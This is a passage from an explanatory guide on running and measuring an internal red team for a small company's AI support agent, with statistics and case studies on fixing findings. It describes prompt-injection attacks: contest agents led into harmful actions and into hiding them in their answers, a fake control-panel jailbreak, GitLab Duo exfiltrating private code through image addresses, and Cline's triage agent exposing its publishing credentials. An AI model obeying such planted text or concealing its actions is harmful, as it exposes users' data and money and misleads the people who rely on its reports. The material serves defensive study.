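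The red teamer closes the finding, because the developer would be judging his own work if he closed it. Before she does, somebody has to confirm that the new rules are running on the live service. The scope excludes live systems, so Ruth gives written permission for a single request, for one cent too much, on an order the company placed itself.

### GitLab's Adoption Rate

GitLab files each red-team recommendation as an issue (an entry in its task tracker) in the project closest to the team that can act on it, so it appears alongside that team's other work. GitLab labels each one as a matter of detections and alerts, security controls, or processes and procedures.

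The teapot finding could produce one of each. The company could add an alert for any refund request that exceeds the price, put the price rule in the refund service, and tell staff to check damage reports against the warehouse's own records.

When GitLab closes an issue, it labels the outcome as adopted, partially adopted or not adopted, and it uses these labels to track its "Adoption Rate". An automated check looks for recommendations without an outcome. The leadership meetings cover the attack path and confirm who owns each recommendation. At the kitchenware company, Ruth, Colin and the developer could hold such a meeting in 15 minutes.

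The rate measures how readily the organisation acts on the red team's advice. If colleagues reject most of the recommendations, the team may be explaining them badly or asking for the wrong things. But GitLab gives no formula for the rate, so it isn't clear how partly adopted recommendations count.

A high adoption rate could also hide the most important failures. Suppose the kitchenware company's red team makes 24 recommendations in a year and its colleagues adopt 22. The rate is 92%, even if one of the two they rejected would have stopped strangers from getting customers' addresses. A team that wants a higher rate could recommend more small, easy changes.

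Adoption does not prove that a fix works. GitLab expects an outcome label within one week of delivering a recommendation, and few teams can redesign a service in that time, so some "adopted" labels may record a decision to act rather than a finished repair. A small company with about 24 findings a year hardly needs an adoption rate. Ruth can read the whole list every month, including each open finding's severity, owner, age and last retest result.

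### How many AI findings companies fix

The most detailed figures come from Cobalt's penetration tests, which the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, analyses each year. The institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* draws on more than 16,500 tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Companies had resolved 38% of the high-risk findings from tests of AI applications, the lowest share for any type of test. The figure was 21% in the 2025 report.

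The typical organisation resolves 86% of its high-risk findings, but that figure is an average across organisations, while the 38% seems to be a share of all AI findings combined. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) gives a fairer comparison, a resolution rate of 77.3% for API tests, which is still far higher than the rate for AI. AI tests are also newer, so developers may have had less time to fix the problems those tests found.

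Cobalt says this is because many companies depend on a model provider for the fix, lack people who understand the problem, or are in a hurry to launch. The first reason only partly applies to the kitchenware company, which can't change the model but can change the refund service the same afternoon if it has to.

Cobalt reports that companies took 19 days to resolve a high-risk AI finding in 2025 and 36 days in 2026. It argues that companies fixed the easy findings first and have now started on those that need a redesign. This is plausible, because the share of resolved findings also rose. However, Cobalt called the 19 days a mean in 2025 and a median in 2026, so the two figures may not be comparable. Both also exclude unfixed findings.

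The half-life is the time it takes to fix half of all high-risk findings, so it accounts for those left unfixed. Across all types of test, it was 10 days for the best organisations and 249 days for the slowest tenth.

Small organisations are fairly quick to fix what a test finds. In the 2025 report, those with up to 100 employees took a median of 27 days to resolve a serious finding of any type, compared with 61 days for those with more than 5,000. The kitchenware company's 18 days would be quick, but not unusually so. Cobalt sells tests and benefits from alarming figures. However, its customers have chosen to pay for a test, so other companies may do worse.

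Official deadlines can be too short for fixing red-team findings. The Stack reports that the NCSC suggests updating internet-facing software within five days, but that only involves installing a fix the supplier has already written. According to Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026), companies often aim to resolve high-risk findings within seven days, but the median organisation takes 39. A small company could instead require staff to contain high and critical findings the same day and put a lasting fix in place within 30 days.

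Colin should look at the dates himself. In Cobalt's survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners, 57% of executives believed their organisation consistently met its deadlines for fixes, but only 15% of practitioners agreed.

### Reports from outsiders

Customers and security researchers will sometimes find a weakness before the red team does. The company needs a published address for their reports, a named person to read them, and someone to cover that person's holidays. Messages to that address must bypass the support agent, which might mistake a warning about stolen refunds for a refund request. Whoever reads a report should reply within two working days and add it to the same list as the red team's findings, where it needs an owner and is subject to the same severity rule.

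The red teamer then tries to reproduce the problem on the isolated test copy. She shouldn't open a stranger's files or run their code on her own laptop, because the report may be an attack, like the fake bug report in Block's operation.

Cline, which makes an open-source AI tool for programmers, left a private report of a security flaw unanswered for 39 days. In December 2025 it had set up an AI agent to sort the problem reports that anyone could post about its software, and let the agent run commands. The researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could use the agent to steal the credentials Cline used to publish its software. In *Clinejection*, written under the name adnanthekhan, he describes submitting the report on 1 January 2026, then trying emails and a direct message to the chief executive. He published the flaw on 9 February.

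*Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company's own account, confirms that Cline did not address the January report until Khan went public. Cline then removed the agent within 30 minutes. The fix was easy, and the delay came from nobody dealing with the report. Cline has since promised a formal process with deadlines and someone to monitor the inbox.

Cline also failed to check its repair properly. It meant to cancel all the exposed credentials, but someone deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry of software packages. The management page showed no active tokens, so the team thought it had finished. On 10 February, Khan forwarded an anonymous claim that the stolen credentials still worked, and Cline replied the next day that it had replaced them all.

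On 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. That version installed another, harmless program and remained current for about eight hours. Cline now tests cancelled credentials directly instead of relying on the management page. Ruth should do the same with the live payment key found in the test copy's settings. She has already replaced it, but the finding should stay open until she has tried the old key and the payment service has refused it.

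## Whether the team finds weaknesses before attackers do

If the bookkeeper searches the kitchenware company's live records and finds no refund larger than the customer's payment, the red team found the teapot trick before any thief used it. That one success doesn't show that the team will usually find weaknesses before attackers do.

The claim that an internal red team protects a company from attackers has four premises:

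1. The team looks where attackers will look.
2. It finds the weakness before they do.
3. The company fixes the weakness before anyone exploits it.
4. The fix keeps working.

The team prevents an attack only if all four conditions hold for the weakness it exploits. If each condition held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only 41% of the time.

### Where the team looks

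Two employees who work together and share the same assumptions may search thoroughly in places that attackers ignore. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) found some support for this in about 31,000 security reports on Firefox and on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Insiders and outside bug hunters reported significantly different types of flaw.

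The researchers also identified 37 Chromium flaws that attackers had exploited. All 37 affected the stable version that the public uses, compared with 79% of the hunters' reports and 50% of the insiders'. This comparison is a little unfair to the insiders, because a flaw they catch in a development version may never reach the public. Atefi and colleagues warn that the pattern may not generalise, because there were so few exploited flaws.

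Attackers also outnumber the team, and the 2026 contest on indirect prompt injection gives some idea of what a crowd can find. Dziemian and colleagues offered $40,000 in prizes over three weeks. In each scenario, contestants could plant text in one place, such as a product review or a code comment, and had to use it to make an AI agent take a particular harmful action. In most scenarios, they also had to make the agent hide what had happened in its final answer.

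The 464 contestants made about 585 attempts each on average, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. At least one attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds, and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents that used tools in areas such as online shopping and finance, and 2.5% of the time against coding agents. However, real criminals would have a harder task than the contestants.

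One contestant wrote the most widely effective group of attacks, 63 near-identical texts that presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel. They worked against nine models. A company that picked two of the 464 contestants at random for its red team would have had about a 0.4% chance of getting that person.

A small team can reuse some of the crowd's attacks. The organisers published 95 successful ones, but none worked on any of the closed models in the contest, so they would help little if the kitchenware company uses one of those models. The organisers also offer to run their full collection of 2,679 attacks against a model on request. Asking them to do this seems a better use of the red teamer's time than trying to match 464 people.

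The team also doesn't have to think of the same email as the attacker. A forged warehouse report and a fake control panel look nothing alike, but a thief who uses either still needs the refund service to pay. The rules that the developer added to that service limit any refund to what the customer paid. For harms like these, the team needs to find the few places where the agent can do damage, and the list of the agent's tools is a good start. This approach doesn't help with abusive answers, which can reach a customer without passing any such check.

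### A race with invented numbers

A simple model, with numbers chosen only for illustration, shows how much a head start matters. Suppose the support agent has one weakness. The team finds it at a rate *a* of 0.1 per week, or roughly a 10% chance each week until it does. All attackers together find it at a rate *b* of 0.3 per week.

If both sides start on the same day, the chance that the team is first is *a*/(*a* + *b*), or 25%. Now suppose the team starts *T* weeks early, because it can test the agent before launch. The chance that it still hasn't found the weakness by launch day is e^(−*aT*). Only then does the race begin, and attackers win it with a chance of *b*/(*a* + *b*). The chance that the team is first is therefore:

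1 − e^(−*aT*) × *b*/(*a* + *b*)

With a six-week head start, e^(−0.6) is about 0.55. Multiplying by 0.75 gives 0.41, so the team finds the weakness first 59% of the time.

Finding a weakness first is useful only if the company fixes it in time. The last column of the table assumes that the company fixes every weakness it finds before launch, but takes 18 days to fix any it finds afterwards and does nothing to contain them in the meantime.

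| Head start | Team finds it first | Company fixes it before attackers find it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 12% |
| 2 weeks | 39% | 28% |
| 6 weeks | 59% | 51% |
| 12 weeks | 77% | 73% |

Once the agent is live, a slow fix halves the team's chances of beating attackers. Same-day containment, such as Ruth's decision to have staff approve every refund, raises the figures in the last column almost to those in the middle one. A head start helps even more, but the kitchenware company didn't have one in November because customers were already emailing the agent when the exercise began. The company was probably lucky with the teapot, and it would do better to test the agent's next new power before customers can use it.

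### How often two searches find the same flaw

The model assumes that each side's rate stays constant and that the two searches are independent. Research on ordinary software suggests that neither assumption is quite right.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, examined a private collection of more than 200 exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. All of them used zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws for which nobody has released a fix. Other people found and disclosed 0.9% of these flaws in a typical 90 days, about 5.8% in a typical year, and 40% over the full 14 years.

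*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reported higher figures. At least two separate parties had reported 12.7% of the 2,679 flaws it examined in four software projects, ranging from 3.5% for the encryption library OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android. The paper's first version had put the figure at 15% to 20% within a year. *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) explains that Google's own testing software had generated many of the Chrome duplicates, and that others came from one person reporting the same flaw repeatedly.

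Both studies could miss flaws that attackers find and keep secret, an objection Jason Healey of Columbia University made to the RAND figures in The Intercept (2017). Those flaws matter most to a red team.

A low overlap gives the team more time to fix what it finds, because attackers will probably not find the same flaw this month. But attackers may be finding other flaws. Ablon and Bogart point out that the overlap could be low because flaws are hard to find, or because there are so many that two searchers rarely find the same one. If there are many, fixing one hardly slows an attacker down, which is another reason to enforce the refund rules in code.

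The rates don't stay constant, either. Atefi and colleagues found that the chance of a second discovery dropped steeply in the first few days after a report and then declined slowly. They think a limited pool of flaws is quick to find, while others stay hidden for a long time. If both sides' rates are five times as high as before for an easy flaw, the team's six-week head start gives it a 96% chance of finding the flaw first in the race model. For a hard flaw, with rates one-fifth as high as before, its chance is 33%. Testing before launch therefore works best against the flaws that an opportunist would find.

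Searches for weaknesses are not always independent. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, was in the code for years before two separate groups found it within days of each other in 2014. A newly published technique can similarly lead defenders and attackers to the same weakness at the same time. A team that tested the agent in March has no head start on a technique that appears in May, so it has to test again.

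### When both sides use AI

AI tools have made searches for weaknesses faster, and may have made different people more likely to find the same ones. According to wtarreau's *Significant raise of reports* (2026), the security mailing list for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, used to get two or three reports a week. By March 2026 it was getting five to ten a day, and most were correct. The list was also getting duplicate reports every day, with two people finding the same bug, which wtarreau says had never happened before. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, warned people who find bugs with AI tools that somebody else has probably found them too (Help Net Security, *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, 2026).

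A comparison by the security firm Echo seems to suggest the opposite. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws*, Echo had three models examine the same three software packages. They flagged 121 possible flaws, 100 of which came from a single model, and all three agreed on only one. Each model ran only once, and Echo has a commercial interest because it sells software security.

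Both findings could be true. When very many people search the same code with a handful of tools, duplicates will turn up even if any two searches have little in common. The kitchenware company therefore can't infer much from one scan by one model about what an attacker's model would find. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, similarly recommends using both an AI bug finder and a fuzzer, an older kind of tool that feeds a program generated input until something breaks. Over six months, Google's AI bug finder reported 45 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while a fuzzer reported 37. Only 25% of the reported bugs overlapped, though dedicated experiments put the potential overlap at about 60%.

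Less powerful models may soon find a flaw that only the most powerful model has found so far. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) took six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos model and tested whether other models could find them. GPT-5.5 found three in 18 attempts, which cost $61 altogether. Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none.

In the race model, if AI doubles the speed of both sides, a team with a six-week head start raises its chance of finding a weakness first from 59% to 77%, because it can search more of the system before attackers start. With no head start, the chance stays at 25%. But if the company still takes 18 days to fix a weakness in a live system and doesn't contain it, its chance of closing the weakness in time falls from 12% to 5%. If only the attackers get faster, the chance of finding a weakness first falls from 59% to 53%, even with a six-week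 head start.

Fixing vulnerabilities seems to lag behind finding them. The Linux kernel's security list had to bring in more maintainers to handle the reports. An AI system built by Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, reported 14,090 vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects in two months. Unit 42 estimates that companies take an average of 55 days to install a fix. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) notes that Unit 42 has not named any affected projects, so outsiders can't check the count. Even if the true number is much smaller, the projects' maintainers will need a lot of time to deal with the reports.

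The kitchenware company is in a better position than an open-source project. It runs the only copy of its refund service, so it doesn't have to wait for anyone else to install a fix. Its own AI tools can also read the code, the system prompt and the logs, which an outsider's usually can't. That advantage is limited, since CodeWall's automated attacker got into McKinsey's platform from the outside. AI probably helps a small team that tests before launch and contains what it finds the same day, but it makes things worse for a company that does neither.

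### Fixing it in time, and keeping it fixed

With ordinary software, a company may have some time between an attacker finding a flaw and doing damage with it. In the RAND study, turning a flaw into a working exploit took a median of 22 days. There is no such delay with the support agent, because an email that tricks it into paying is already a working exploit. The company may not learn of the flaw until the money is gone.

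This is a serious objection to relying on repairs alone, and the best response is to contain the weakness, as Ruth did when she switched off automatic refunds. Some weaknesses can be contained only by turning the agent off. The owner should decide before an exercise what finding would justify that, because the decision is harder with 30 customers waiting for an answer.

A published fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. This matters for software that customers install themselves, since many will be slow to update. It matters much less for the refund service, because customers never see its code.

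Even a timely fix may not last, especially if it depends on how a particular model behaves. Dziemian and colleagues reran their 2,679 successful attacks on several models. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, so an upgrade can stop many old attacks but not all. On Kimi K2, they worked 30% of the time when the model reasoned before answering and 35% when it didn't, so a company that switched off reasoning to save money could weaken a defence without changing its code.

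The price rule in the refund service doesn't have this problem. For fixes that do depend on the model, somebody has to run the regression tests before a new model or setting goes live.

### GitLab's AI assistant

Two outside reports about GitLab show how hard it can be to judge a red team from published cases. GitLab Duo is an AI assistant built into GitLab's platform for software developers. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* describes how the firm's researchers hid instructions in comments, source code and merge requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Duo read the hidden instructions when a developer asked it about that material.

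Duo could read whatever the developer could, including private projects. The instructions were to fetch private code, encode it and put the result into the web address of an image. The developer asked only an ordinary question about a file. When Duo's answer appeared on the screen, the developer's browser requested the image from the researchers' server and sent them the code as part of the address.

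Legit Security reported the problem on 12 February 2025 and published its account on 22 May. By then, GitLab had stopped Duo from displaying images and forms that point to outside addresses. This blocked the route through which the code had leaked, even if a hidden instruction could still influence the model. GitLab also told the researchers that it had fixed the prompt injection, though their account doesn't explain how.

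Legit Security, an outside company, found a serious weakness in GitLab's Duo when developers could already use it. GitLab may still have fixed it before any attacker used it, as Legit Security describes only its own demonstration and no real theft.

An outsider's report can give a company time to act before a launch, as the other report did for GitLab. According to GitLab's *Securing AI together* (2025), Persistent Security told the company about an industry-wide prompt injection problem, and GitLab put mitigations in place before the public beta of its Duo Agent Platform in July 2025. GitLab wrote this account to promote its work with researchers and doesn't describe the flaw, so it is hard to tell how much harm the mitigations prevented.

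Neither case shows that GitLab's red team missed anything. According to GitLab's handbook, employees who want help finding bugs in the product should ask the Security Research team rather than the red team. The red team imitates attackers who target the company, mainly to test its defences. In June 2025, GitLab set up a group to improve the security of its AI features and chose people from product security and engineering, according to GitLab's *AI Security Working Group* (2025). To judge who missed the weakness in Duo, an outsider would need to know who had tested Duo before February 2025 and what they had tried.

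The kitchenware company has no Security Research team. If a stranger reports that its support agent leaks addresses, the company should investigate, because the report may well reveal something about how well the red team works.

### How to tell whether the team works

The number of findings is the easiest thing to measure, but it is weak evidence. If the team reports 24 findings one year and 12 the next, the agent may have become safer, or the testers may have had less time. A team can also turn one missing check in the refund service into a dozen findings by reporting every email that exploits it. The total also depends on how much the findings are checked before they are counted. In Echo's comparison, the models' nine runs produced 446 findings. Removing duplicates and other clutter left 152. Echo then tried to exploit 55 of those and confirmed 42.

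A count of flaws gives each one equal weight, though some are more useful to fix than others. Atefi and colleagues argue that the value of a report depends on how likely an attacker was to find the flaw before a friendly searcher did. Severity also matters. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) counts the vulnerabilities in each firm's software and separates out those that could do more damage than the median flaw. A small company can identify its more severe flaws by reading its list of findings.

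Four other kinds of evidence say more about whether the team is getting there first:

| Evidence | Good sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found before launch | The team finds most serious flaws before customers can use the feature | Nobody knows how many flaws remain |
| Outside reports | Few concern systems the team has already tested | Thieves don't send reports |
| Planted flaws | The team finds most of them | Colleagues plant the kinds of flaw that colleagues think of |
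| Time to fix | Staff contain serious findings the same day | A few easy fixes can hide one that has waited for months |

An outside report counts as a miss only if the weakness existed at the last test, the system was in scope, and the team was supposed to imitate that kind of attacker. After a miss, the red teamer should check her logs to see whether she never tried that route or gave up too early, because the two mistakes need different remedies. A year with no outside reports is encouraging only if people know where to send them and the bookkeeper still checks the refunds.

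To test the team with planted flaws, a developer outside it spends half a day adding a few weaknesses to the test copy, such as an order lookup that doesn't check who is asking. The developer keeps a sealed list of the weaknesses and removes them after the exercise. If the team finds four out of five, its measured detection rate is 80%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 38% to 96%, so one trial can reveal a team that misses nearly everything but can't distinguish a good team from an excellent one.

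If the company hires an outside tester, it can also use the overlap between the two testers' findings to estimate how many weaknesses both missed. Suppose the red teamer and the outsider test the same version of the agent without seeing each other's results. The red teamer finds six weaknesses, the outsider finds five, and three are on both lists. The red teamer therefore found three of the outsider's five, or 60%. If she found the same share of all the weaknesses, there are about 6 / 0.6 = 10 in total. Together they have found eight, so about two remain.

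The estimate is rough with such small numbers and probably too low, because both testers tend to find the easy weaknesses. If the two lists have nothing in common, the method gives no estimate. The company should then assume that many weaknesses remain, unless the testers looked at different parts of the agent.
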